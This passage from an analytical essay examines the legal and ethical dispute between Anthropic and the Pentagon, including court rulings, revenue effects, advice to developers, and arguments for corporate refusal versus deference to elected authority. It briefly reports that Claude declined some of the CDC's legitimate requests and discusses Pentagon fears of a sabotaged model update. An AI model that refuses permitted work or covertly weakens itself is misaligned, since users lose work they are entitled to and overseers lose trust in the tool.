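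The wording gives the majority some support. Congress could have copied the 2010 law in 2018, but it replaced "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". "Extract data", another item in the list, doesn't necessarily imply malice either. But Henderson's reading produces a more sensible law. A mapping company that limits a licence to 500 users also "declines to allow" the 501st user. Congress probably didn't mean to let an agency call that company a national security risk when the agency could buy another map.

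### Where the two rulings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the courts answering different questions. Openly refusing a contract term could fall outside the 2010 definition and still meet the 2018 one. The D.C. Circuit also wasn't reviewing Trump's order or the boycott, so its decision didn't revive them.

| Government measure | Legal basis | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
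| Choosing another supplier | Ordinary purchasing powers | Lawful |
| Order to all agencies to stop using Claude | Presidential directive | Blocked for most of the agencies Anthropic sued |
| Ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | Struck down |
| Designation under the 2010 law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Struck down |
| Designation under the 2018 law | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Upheld, with a rehearing request pending |
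| Compelled supply | Defense Production Act | Threatened but not used |

The courts disagree about the government's motive. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same dispute. Lin found that he was mainly punishing criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that he was responding to a contract term. The D.C. Circuit's finding is fairly narrow, because the majority rejected the idea that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic's views on AI regulation, while Lin was more concerned with the company's public criticism of the Pentagon. Even so, it is hard to see how both courts can be right about why Hegseth acted.

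They also disagree about whether the process was fair and the case urgent. The 2018 law lets an agency exclude a supplier first and hear from it later, but only in an urgent case. Lin saw no urgency. The Pentagon had given itself six months to remove Claude, which is a long time to keep using software that might be sabotaged. The Pentagon could answer that removing it overnight would also have been dangerous. That would justify a slow removal, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't have had a week to reply before the designation.

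The Ninth Circuit and the D.C. Circuit don't have to follow each other's rulings, so the Ninth Circuit could uphold Lin's judgment while the D.C. Circuit's remains in place. The Supreme Court might then have to settle the constitutional questions.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either before the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also noted that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling.

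Full-court rehearings are rare because a majority of the active judges must vote for one. But in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear this case. He notes that it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The rehearing request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

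### What refusal and acceptance cost

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. The company told Lin that if all the measures took full effect, they would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the lost contract accounts for at most 5% of the lost revenue, and nearly all the rest would come from other customers.

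Anthropic made that forecast itself for a lawsuit, although the government offered no evidence against it. The recorded losses were much smaller. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which was unrelated to weapons. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Law firms advised defence contractors to reconsider their ties to the company, and trade associations told the court that their members had had contracts terminated and partnerships frozen.

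The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company by then. Her reasoning is fair for the boycott and the order to all agencies, but the injunction didn't cover the designation under the 2018 law, which was in force the whole time. Anthropic might have grown faster without the designation, but the growth suggests that a large company with mostly private customers can survive being excluded from defence work, though a start-up that sells mainly to the military probably could not.

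OpenAI wasn't a party to either case, and the court records contain no comparable figures for it. It gained access to classified work within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, but it now shares that work with six other suppliers. Protests from its own staff and users led it to amend the deal. Clearinghouse lists a brief that OpenAI and Google employees filed in a personal capacity to support Anthropic. None of this shows whether accepting the Pentagon's terms made OpenAI more money than it cost.

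### Retaliation under other legal systems

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that the dispute could not have happened this way in Europe. That is probably true of a boycott announced on social media, because EU procurement law lists the grounds on which public bodies may exclude a supplier and lets the supplier challenge its exclusion. But the EU's defence procurement directive lets a government exclude a company it considers too unreliable for national security, even on secret evidence. A European ministry could plausibly use that power against a developer that reserved the right to refuse lawful military work.

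The United Kingdom's Procurement Act 2023 lets ministers put a supplier on a public debarment list for national security reasons. They must normally notify the company first, and it can appeal to a court. In China a developer would have far less room to refuse, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work.

### What a developer can prepare for

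A developer should keep its contract negotiations separate from its public criticism. American courts protect the criticism much more reliably than the refusal, and the government will try to present any punishment as a response to the refusal. Anthropic benefited from months of courteous emails, which Lin contrasted with Hegseth's posts. But on 27 February Amodei sent his staff a memo that called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and some of the Pentagon's messaging "straight up lies". The memo leaked within days, too late to have influenced the designation, but the government still used it in court.

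A developer can maintain this separation and still publish its limits and the reasons for them, without discussing the government's drafts or motives. Citizens have an interest in knowing that their government wants to analyse their data in bulk, and a developer that never mentions it avoids some risk but also gives up some public support.

Exceptions have to be written into the contract before anyone needs them. Michael accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He based this on a December meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. The leaders may well have meant the offer of exceptions as flexibility, but to an officer in the middle of an operation, it would sound like having to ask a company for permission.

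A government can also use ordinary refusals as evidence against a developer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its requests, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases can look suspicious. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the record suggests the CDC thought the refusals were deliberate. The government still cited the incident as a reason for distrust. A developer should test its model on an agency's real tasks before delivery and give the agency a list of what the model will refuse.

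The D.C. Circuit majority counted restrictions built into the model as part of the risk. A developer could reduce its exposure by relying only on contract terms, but it would lose the built-in restrictions, which are the one safeguard that still works inside a closed network. It seems better to keep a few trained refusals, disclose them fully and have the agency approve them in writing. This wouldn't guarantee protection under the majority's definition of the risk, but it would make a claim of sabotage much harder to sustain.

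The developer also needs to know how much of its revenue comes from companies that work for the government. A contractor that uses Claude in a weapons system has to comply with a valid designation, while one that uses it for payroll generally doesn't. Contracts with these customers could allow them to leave only if a binding legal order covers their use, and the developer could have a plain explanation of the law ready to send them on the first day. Anthropic waited 27 days after Trump's post for Lin's injunction, so another developer should be able to survive at least a month of customer panic without help from a court.

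Finally, the contract should provide for a transition. The Pentagon called Anthropic an unacceptable risk and also required up to six more months of service, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. A clause agreed in advance could give the customer time to leave without letting it drop the restrictions on its way out:

> If either party ends this agreement, the developer will keep the current model available for 180 days at the current price. The usage restrictions will continue to apply. The developer will not change or replace the model during this period without the customer's written consent.

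The last sentence protects the customer by ruling out the poisoned update that the Pentagon said it feared. The department could check compliance by comparing the model's files with the version it had approved.

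## Refusal or deference to democratic authority

A developer that has prepared for retaliation still has to decide whether it should refuse. Nobody in this debate thinks a company should help with plainly illegal requests. Uses that the law permits, or that officials say it permits, are harder to decide. The developer can defer to elected government on which of those uses to pursue, or it can refuse to supply a model for some of them.

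In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI both combine refusal with deference. Amodei said he accepted "98% or 99%" of what the Pentagon wanted to do, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. OpenAI talks more about deference, but it also lists uses it won't support.

### The argument for deference

The argument runs as follows:

1. Elected government has the authority to choose among lawful uses of the tools it buys.
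2. A company has no mandate from voters to make that choice.
3. If a few suppliers can veto lawful uses, power passes from voters to those suppliers.
4. Suppliers should therefore comply with any lawful request.

In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that letting a company set policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" is "not democratic", because Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies write regulations. *Should People Be Free To Deal with the Department of War?*, by the economist David Henderson, quotes the political scientist Amy Zegart objecting to the influence of "one company, elected by nobody". *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* reproduces a post in which Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over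 military operations.

Altman told OpenAI's staff much the same in March 2026. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*, he said they might think the strike on Iran was good and the invasion of Venezuela bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that".

The claim about authority is true of elected government as a whole, but the Pentagon is only one part of it. Congress has passed no statute on what AI may do with data the government buys, and the demand for "any lawful use" came from a department memorandum. Birchtree, a technology blog, argues that the department was relying on executive power rather than on any law passed by elected representatives. Gruber (2026), also a blogger, adds that only Congress can change the department's legal name, and it has not done so.

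A defender could reply that voters chose the president and he may decide whatever Congress leaves open. That seems right about what the department may do with its own staff, but it doesn't oblige anyone else to help. Many American states allow executions, for example, and few people think a doctor who refuses to take part is overruling the legislature.

The same distinction weakens the claim about mandates. Nobody elected Amodei, but he doesn't need a mandate to decide what his own company sells, as he would to command the army. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who sides with Anthropic, thinks the appeal to democracy confuses the idea that elected leaders should control the military with the idea that private citizens must work on whatever those leaders want, which is closer to how autocracies operate.

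When CBS News asked why Americans should trust him over their government, Amodei said that Anthropic could sell what it liked and that it understood what its models could do. The second point is a good reason to limit autonomous weapons, where he worries the models are unreliable, but a weaker reason to limit surveillance, because someone can know how a model works without knowing how much privacy people should give up for safety.

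Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, defends deference on harsher grounds in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argues that if AI is going to be that powerful, the United States won't tolerate a company that decides how the government may use it. In his view, Anthropic must accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it. Wiblin answers that Thompson may be right about how powerful governments behave, but that this doesn't justify the behaviour.

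Thompson's comparison also points to a different remedy. When the United States decided that nuclear technology was too dangerous to leave in private hands, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which applied to everybody. If AI is comparable, Congress has a reason to regulate the whole industry, but the comparison gives the Pentagon little support for punishing one company over one contract. The administration doesn't seem to accept the comparison. In Mounk's interview *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball, the main drafter of President Trump's AI Action Plan, said the administration regarded AI as a fairly normal technology.

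The worry about private vetoes is harder to dismiss, because a supplier the state depends on has power that nobody voted to give it. In February 2026 Claude was the only model the military used for its most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Michael described discovering that dependence as a shock. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) observes that a private model can become so important that officials experience its safety limits as constraints on the state.

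A developer can veto a government's use of its model only while the government depends on that model. By May the Pentagon had seven suppliers for its classified networks. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, write that users prefer the best model to its rivals only about six times out of ten, and that the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models. A government that fears a private veto can keep a second supplier and build its systems so that it can swap models.

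Thompson quotes a subtler worry from Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril. Luckey argues that somebody has to decide what "autonomous" or "defensive" means in a particular operation, and that a company that shares in that decision gains a say over the operation itself. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, replied that Anthropic's exceptions concern "high-level usage areas" and that operational decisions belong to the military. Luckey is right that usage areas and operational decisions will sometimes overlap, which is a reason to write limits that need little interpretation, such as a ban on producing lists of named people from bulk data.

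Even if all the premises were true, they would support only a duty not to stop the government from getting the tool elsewhere, not a duty to supply it. Ball thought the Pentagon had every right to cancel Anthropic's contract but not to punish the company, according to Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’*. If a government can't manage without one supplier, it can try to compel that supplier under a statute and defend the decision in public. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argues that having to look authoritarian and suffer bad publicity for this is "the system functioning as intended".

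### The argument for refusal

The opposing argument has the same shape:

1. A seller shares responsibility for what it knowingly enables.
2. The law lags behind what models can do.
3. Some uses damage the means by which citizens hold their government to account.
4. The fact that a use is lawful is therefore not enough reason to supply it.

Most people would blame a shopkeeper for selling a crowbar to a man who has just described the burglary he is planning, but not for selling crowbars to the general public. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that complicity comes in degrees, depending on, among other things, how bad the wrong is, how much the contributor knew and how much the contribution mattered. By these measures, a developer that sells a ministry a writing assistant is barely complicit in anything the ministry does, while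 one that tunes a model to identify protesters is deeply complicit.

A company may prefer not to ask how its technology is used if knowing would increase its blame. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises a New York Times investigation into American chips used for surveillance in China. The suppliers had advertised the project as a success, then said they hadn't known that the technology might be used against the Uighurs. A company that advertises its part in a surveillance system has had ample opportunity to ask whom the system is used to watch.

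### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address this problem by calling on companies to investigate. They aren't legally binding, but they are the most widely accepted standard on the subject. They make companies responsible for respecting human rights "over and above" obeying national law, so a developer can't meet the standard just by showing that its customer acted legally.

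What a company should do depends on its connection to the harm:

- It may cause the harm itself, for example by compiling a list of dissidents. It should stop.
- It may contribute to harm that somebody else does, for example by tuning a model to help a ministry find dissidents. It should end its contribution and use its influence to reduce whatever harm remains.
- It may have only a link to the harm through its product, as when an agency buys a general model from a reseller and misuses it against the developer's terms. It should use whatever influence it has to prevent the harm.

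A company with too little influence should try to gain more. If it can't, it should consider leaving, but only after weighing the harm that leaving might do. So the principles don't always favour refusal. For example, a developer that can persuade an agency to delete innocent people's records may protect more people by staying.

Privacy isn't an absolute right, and democracies leave it to legislatures and courts, not company lawyers, to decide which intrusions are justified. But the UN Human Rights Committee said in 1988 that an intrusion can be arbitrary even when the law provides for it, so a company can't simply rely on local law to decide whether an intrusion is justified. Companies should use their own judgement only where an abuse is serious and clear, and leave close cases to courts.

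Developers can also be complicit through their private customers. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations asked what Anthropic would do if it found that 80% of the largest data brokers used its software. A developer that won't analyse bought data for the Pentagon but helps brokers prepare the same data for sale is still helping the Pentagon get its profiles. Duffy hopes that companies that object to surveillance will support stronger privacy laws, even though such laws could make it harder to train their own models.

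### Lagging law and damaged accountability

The law lags because AI has removed the cost that once limited surveillance, while the statutes have stayed the same. Ball made this point to Mounk, and Thompson agrees that many safeguards were just "friction". Thompson is uneasy about AI surveillance, but he concludes that the country needs new laws and stronger oversight, which he considers a better answer than cheering on an unelected executive.

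Congress has considered several bills to restrict purchases of personal data, so it hasn't overlooked the problem, as the word "lag" implies. A legislature that knows about a gap and leaves it open may be making a choice, though a stalled bill isn't a vote in favour of mass profiling. The lag is a good reason for a provisional refusal, and a developer that relies on it should explain what kind of law would change its decision.

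Amodei told CBS News that the arrangement was "not tenable" in the long term and that Congress needed to act. Asked how Congress could catch up if AI kept accelerating, he answered that there is "only catching up once", because the serious issues are few. This seems optimistic, because new capabilities will probably raise new issues, and a private rule meant to fill a short gap could last for years.

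The damage to accountability is a better reason for refusing, because the case for deference depends partly on accountability. People are supposed to accept a government's choices partly because they can vote it out. If the government uses a model to identify and frighten its critics, fewer people will organise against it, and its claim to deference weakens. OpenAI accepts a version of this argument. Its July 2026 principles leave hard tradeoffs to governments only "[a]s long as" they are accountable to the public and act within the rule of law, and the principles exclude uses that circumvent elections or oversight.

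Almost any disputed policy can look like an attack on democracy to its opponents, who say so about voter identification rules, redrawn electoral districts and tax audits of charities. A developer whose staff mostly vote the same way will notice some threats more readily than others. It can reduce this bias by naming the particular acts it will refuse to assist, such as inventing evidence or deleting records that an inspector has requested. Before each refusal, it should ask whether it would refuse the same request from the other party.

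Some scholars think private refusal is a bad way to govern even when the company is right. In a commentary on the dispute, Brianna Rosen of Oxford called contracts no substitute for a proper legal framework. Rosen notes that OpenAI negotiated its safeguards behind closed doors, without congressional oversight, and that neither its agreement nor Anthropic's forbade mass surveillance of foreigners. Under this system, people are protected only if a company thought to protect them. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) credits Anthropic with resisting a government more forcefully than any other major AI company has, but argues that the choice of bombing targets shouldn't "depend on the moral fortitude of a single CEO".

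That argument about who should make the rules in the long run is convincing, but it is less useful to the chief executive, who has to reply to the Pentagon by Friday regardless of what Congress should have done.

### Whether a rival will sell anyway

OpenAI struck its deal with the Pentagon hours after President Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, had already told PBS that Anthropic's bargaining power was limited because its competitors had accepted all lawful uses. Critics conclude that refusal is futile, because the government gets a model from another company anyway and the principled company loses its influence.

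*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes an earlier refusal that fits this pattern, in which Google employees revolted against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided in 2018 not to renew the contract, and Palantir later took over much of the work, including the Maven system used in the strikes on Iran. In 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

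AI companies would find it hard to block a government by refusing, even if each one was very likely to refuse. Suppose seven suppliers decide independently and each has a 90% chance of refusing some use. The chance that all seven refuse is 0.9^7, or about 48%, so the government would find a willing supplier slightly more often than not. In reality, refusal is even less likely to work because open-weight models are also available.

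A refusal that doesn't prevent a use can still delay it. Amodei said uniformed officers had told him that losing Claude would set them back six to 12 months or more. He had an interest in repeating this, but it is plausible, because fitting a new model into classified systems takes time even if the model is equally good. Legislators and courts can act during such a delay. Refusal may also change the terms that other developers get. OpenAI strengthened its contract after Anthropic's refusal started a public argument. The National Security Agency has reportedly kept its Anthropic contract and honoured the company's limits, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

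Whether refusal works is also a separate question from whether the company is to blame for helping. It is a weak defence that another company would have done the same work. In a well-known 1973 example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought that a theory that simply tells George to accept misses something important about his responsibility for what he himself does.

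Altman is in much the same position as George. According to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*, he warned his staff that Elon Musk's xAI could tell the Pentagon "we'll do whatever you want". This implies that a cautious supplier does more good inside the Pentagon than outside it, which may be true, but only if that supplier would refuse some requests. A company that complies with every lawful request has the same effect as its less scrupulous rival, even if it complies reluctantly. Altman's warning therefore supports supplying the government on conditions, but not complete deference.

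### When every supplier refuses

If one developer's refusal rarely works, developers might be tempted to refuse together. A joint refusal would make the worry about private vetoes more serious, because the government would have no other supplier.

Drug makers similarly blocked the sale of their products for lethal injection. By 2016, when Pfizer restricted its products, every maker of federally approved drugs that states might use for executions had done so. Voters in those states had elected governments that supported the death penalty, and the courts allowed it. The refusals delayed many executions but didn't abolish capital punishment. States bought from small pharmacies that mix their own drugs, passed laws to hide their suppliers' identities and, in Alabama, switched to nitrogen gas. Opponents of the death penalty can welcome the delays but should be uneasy about the method, since companies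 could use it just as well against a policy those opponents support.

Joint refusal may also be illegal. Competitors generally can't agree not to sell, even for good reasons. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low prices led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that they couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, is interested in letting regulators state publicly that they won't treat a narrow agreement to slow AI development as a cartel, but he warns about companies that present anti-competitive conduct as safety. An agreement not to serve the Pentagon would need at least as much care.

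Companies that reach the same decision separately are in a much safer position, legally and democratically, because each remains free to change its mind. The more developers join a refusal, the fewer uses it should cover. Few people would complain if every developer refused to help forge election results, but if every developer refused to serve the armed forces, a handful of executives would have deprived a country of a military technology that its enemies still had.

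Governments can use contracts to prevent suppliers from later refusing them service. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* describes Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. It bars the companies from denying service to particular government bodies or stopping it under pressure from a boycott. A developer that signs such a clause gives up the option of refusing service, so it needs to think about every government body the clause covers before signing.

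### Apple and the FBI in 2016

The best-known earlier refusal came in Apple's dispute with the FBI. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered a locked iPhone that one of them had used. Apple handed over the data it already had. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the phone's protections against guessing the passcode, and Apple challenged the order. It argued that the software would endanger every iPhone user and that Congress had never given courts the power to demand it.

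In several ways the FBI had a better claim to Apple's deference than the Pentagon had to Anthropic's ten years later. The FBI had a court order for a single phone, used by a known killer who was dead. His employer owned the phone and had agreed to the search. The government also made its demand in public. The Pentagon's demand was broad, and it involved no judge and no particular suspect. But the order Apple resisted required it to create something new, while the Pentagon mostly wanted new terms for a product it already had.

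A Pew poll that February found that 51% of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone, as the FBI wanted, and 38% thought it shouldn't. On the Pentagon dispute, Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to back companies that restrict military use of their AI as to say the military should use AI however it wants. Polls probably can't settle whether a company may refuse, since they would have given Anthropic a mandate to do so but not Apple.

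The day before a hearing in March, the government said an outside party had offered a way to unlock the phone. The method worked, and a week later the government dropped the case. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI unit working on the phone hadn't asked all its colleagues for help, although one of them knew of a contractor who was most of the way to a solution. Officials may sincerely tell a developer that they have no alternative and still be wrong.

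Apple had suggested that Congress set up a commission to study the issue. Two senators drafted a bill to make companies comply with such orders, but it never became law. No appeals court ruled on the issue, and Congress still hasn't decided what a phone maker must do.

### Four positions between refusal and deference

Few of the people quoted here want complete refusal or complete deference. One compromise is to refuse only uses that attack elections, dissent or oversight. Another is to defer only to governments whose courts and legislatures work, which is the main condition in OpenAI's principles. A developer could also publish its limits and accept that the government may switch to another supplier. Amodei has said Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon should have ended this way, and the Washington Examiner's *War Department’s secondary boycott strategy against Anthropic could backfire*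 also argues that the Pentagon should simply find another supplier.

The last option is to ask the legislature to decide. Rosen, Amodei, Thompson, and Sanders and Schneier all want Congress to act, though they disagree about almost everything else. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told Hendrix that Congress needn't wait for a major new law, since it can already question defence officials about how they use AI. But this option leaves open what a developer should do until Congress decides. Three hypothetical requests show similar gaps in each position.

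| Position | A popular law allows monitoring of everyone | Officials continue a programme that a court has blocked | A government without free elections wants to monitor everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with anything lawful | Supply | Suspend, unless the developer accepts officials' reading of the ruling | Supply, if local law allows it |
| Refuse attacks on elections, dissent or oversight | Depends on who can search the results | Refuse | Refuse |
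| Defer where courts and legislatures work | Supply | Suspend until a court allows it | Refuse |
| Publish limits and accept replacement | Depends on the limits | Depends on the limits | Depends on the limits |
| Ask the legislature to decide | Supply, because it has decided | No guidance | No guidance |

### A popular monitoring law

Suppose that after a bombing, a legislature debates openly and votes by a large majority to let an agency use a model to analyze everyone's purchases, movements and public posts. Most voters approve, and the courts uphold the law.

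Once the legislature has authorized an agency to monitor citizens, a developer can no longer claim that the law has failed to keep up. If it spent years asking the legislature to decide, it will also look foolish when it rejects the decision. But the law permits the monitoring without requiring the developer to help. The developer can still decline because it thinks the law is wrong, provided that it says so openly, leaves in an orderly way and doesn't obstruct the company that replaces it.

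The effect on dissent depends on how access to the results is controlled. If the agency needs a judge's approval before it looks at any named person, journalists and opposition parties keep some protection. If any official can browse the results, the government can see who is meeting whom to campaign for the law's repeal, and the law's popularity when it passed does little to protect them. A developer that refuses only to assist attacks on dissent could reasonably supply the first version and turn down the second.

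If the law compels the developer to help, the developer can challenge the order in court, as Apple did. If it loses, Astral Codex Ten argues that it must either obey or practise civil disobedience and accept the punishment. Secretly weakening the model would be much worse than either, because nobody could hold the company to account for a hidden decision.

### An order that courts have blocked

Suppose a president orders an agency to profile protest organisers, a judge blocks the programme, and the agency carries on. Its lawyers say the ruling doesn't cover the new software.

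This should be the easiest case. Two parts of the state have reached opposite conclusions about what is lawful, but the court's is binding, and deference to democratic authority includes deference to courts. The case becomes difficult only if "lawful" means whatever the executive decides. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the Anthropic dispute as being about whether a company may withhold service for uses "the state has determined are lawful". According to jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon* (2026), OpenAI was willing to let the Pentagon define what counted as lawful surveillance. A developer with such an arrangement would have trouble objecting in time.

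A developer that carries on might also be in contempt itself, because under the federal rules an injunction can bind people who know about it and actively help the defendant break it. The developer should read the order carefully. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal judges can usually block a policy only as far as needed to protect the people who sued, so the programme might remain lawful for everyone else. In that case, the developer should suspend the work the order covers and ask for the agency's legal reasoning in writing before it continues with the rest.

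### A government without free elections

Finally, suppose a government that jails its opponents requests the same monitoring system as in the first case, under an identically worded law. A developer whose policy is to supply anything lawful has no reason to refuse. But Michael's argument doesn't justify supplying the system, because it depends on an elected legislature making the law, and voters here can't replace the people who made it. Asking the legislature to decide is useless for the same reason.

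OpenAI's principles would probably rule out the monitoring itself but leave some room to serve the customer in other ways. OpenAI acknowledges that some important American partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework", and says that strategic alignment may matter but shouldn't settle the question. That wording could allow a hospital system for an undemocratic ally, which seems reasonable, but it could also tempt the company to judge an ally's courts more kindly than a rival's. Using published ratings of elections and judicial independence would make such favouritism harder.

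Many countries fall between the two extremes. They hold elections, but the government controls television or ignores court rulings it dislikes. Even strong democracies "frequently fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programs", according to Steven Feldstein, a researcher quoted in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). A developer should therefore look at the institutions that would check the proposed programme, and ask whether a court has ever stopped one like it.

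A developer that defers to a democratic legislature also has to keep checking whether voters can still reverse that legislature's decisions. A monitoring system approved by a free legislature could help a later government find its opponents before they organise, and the next election might then not be free. If the developer supplied the system because voters could still repeal the law, that reason would no longer hold, though the contract might have years to run.
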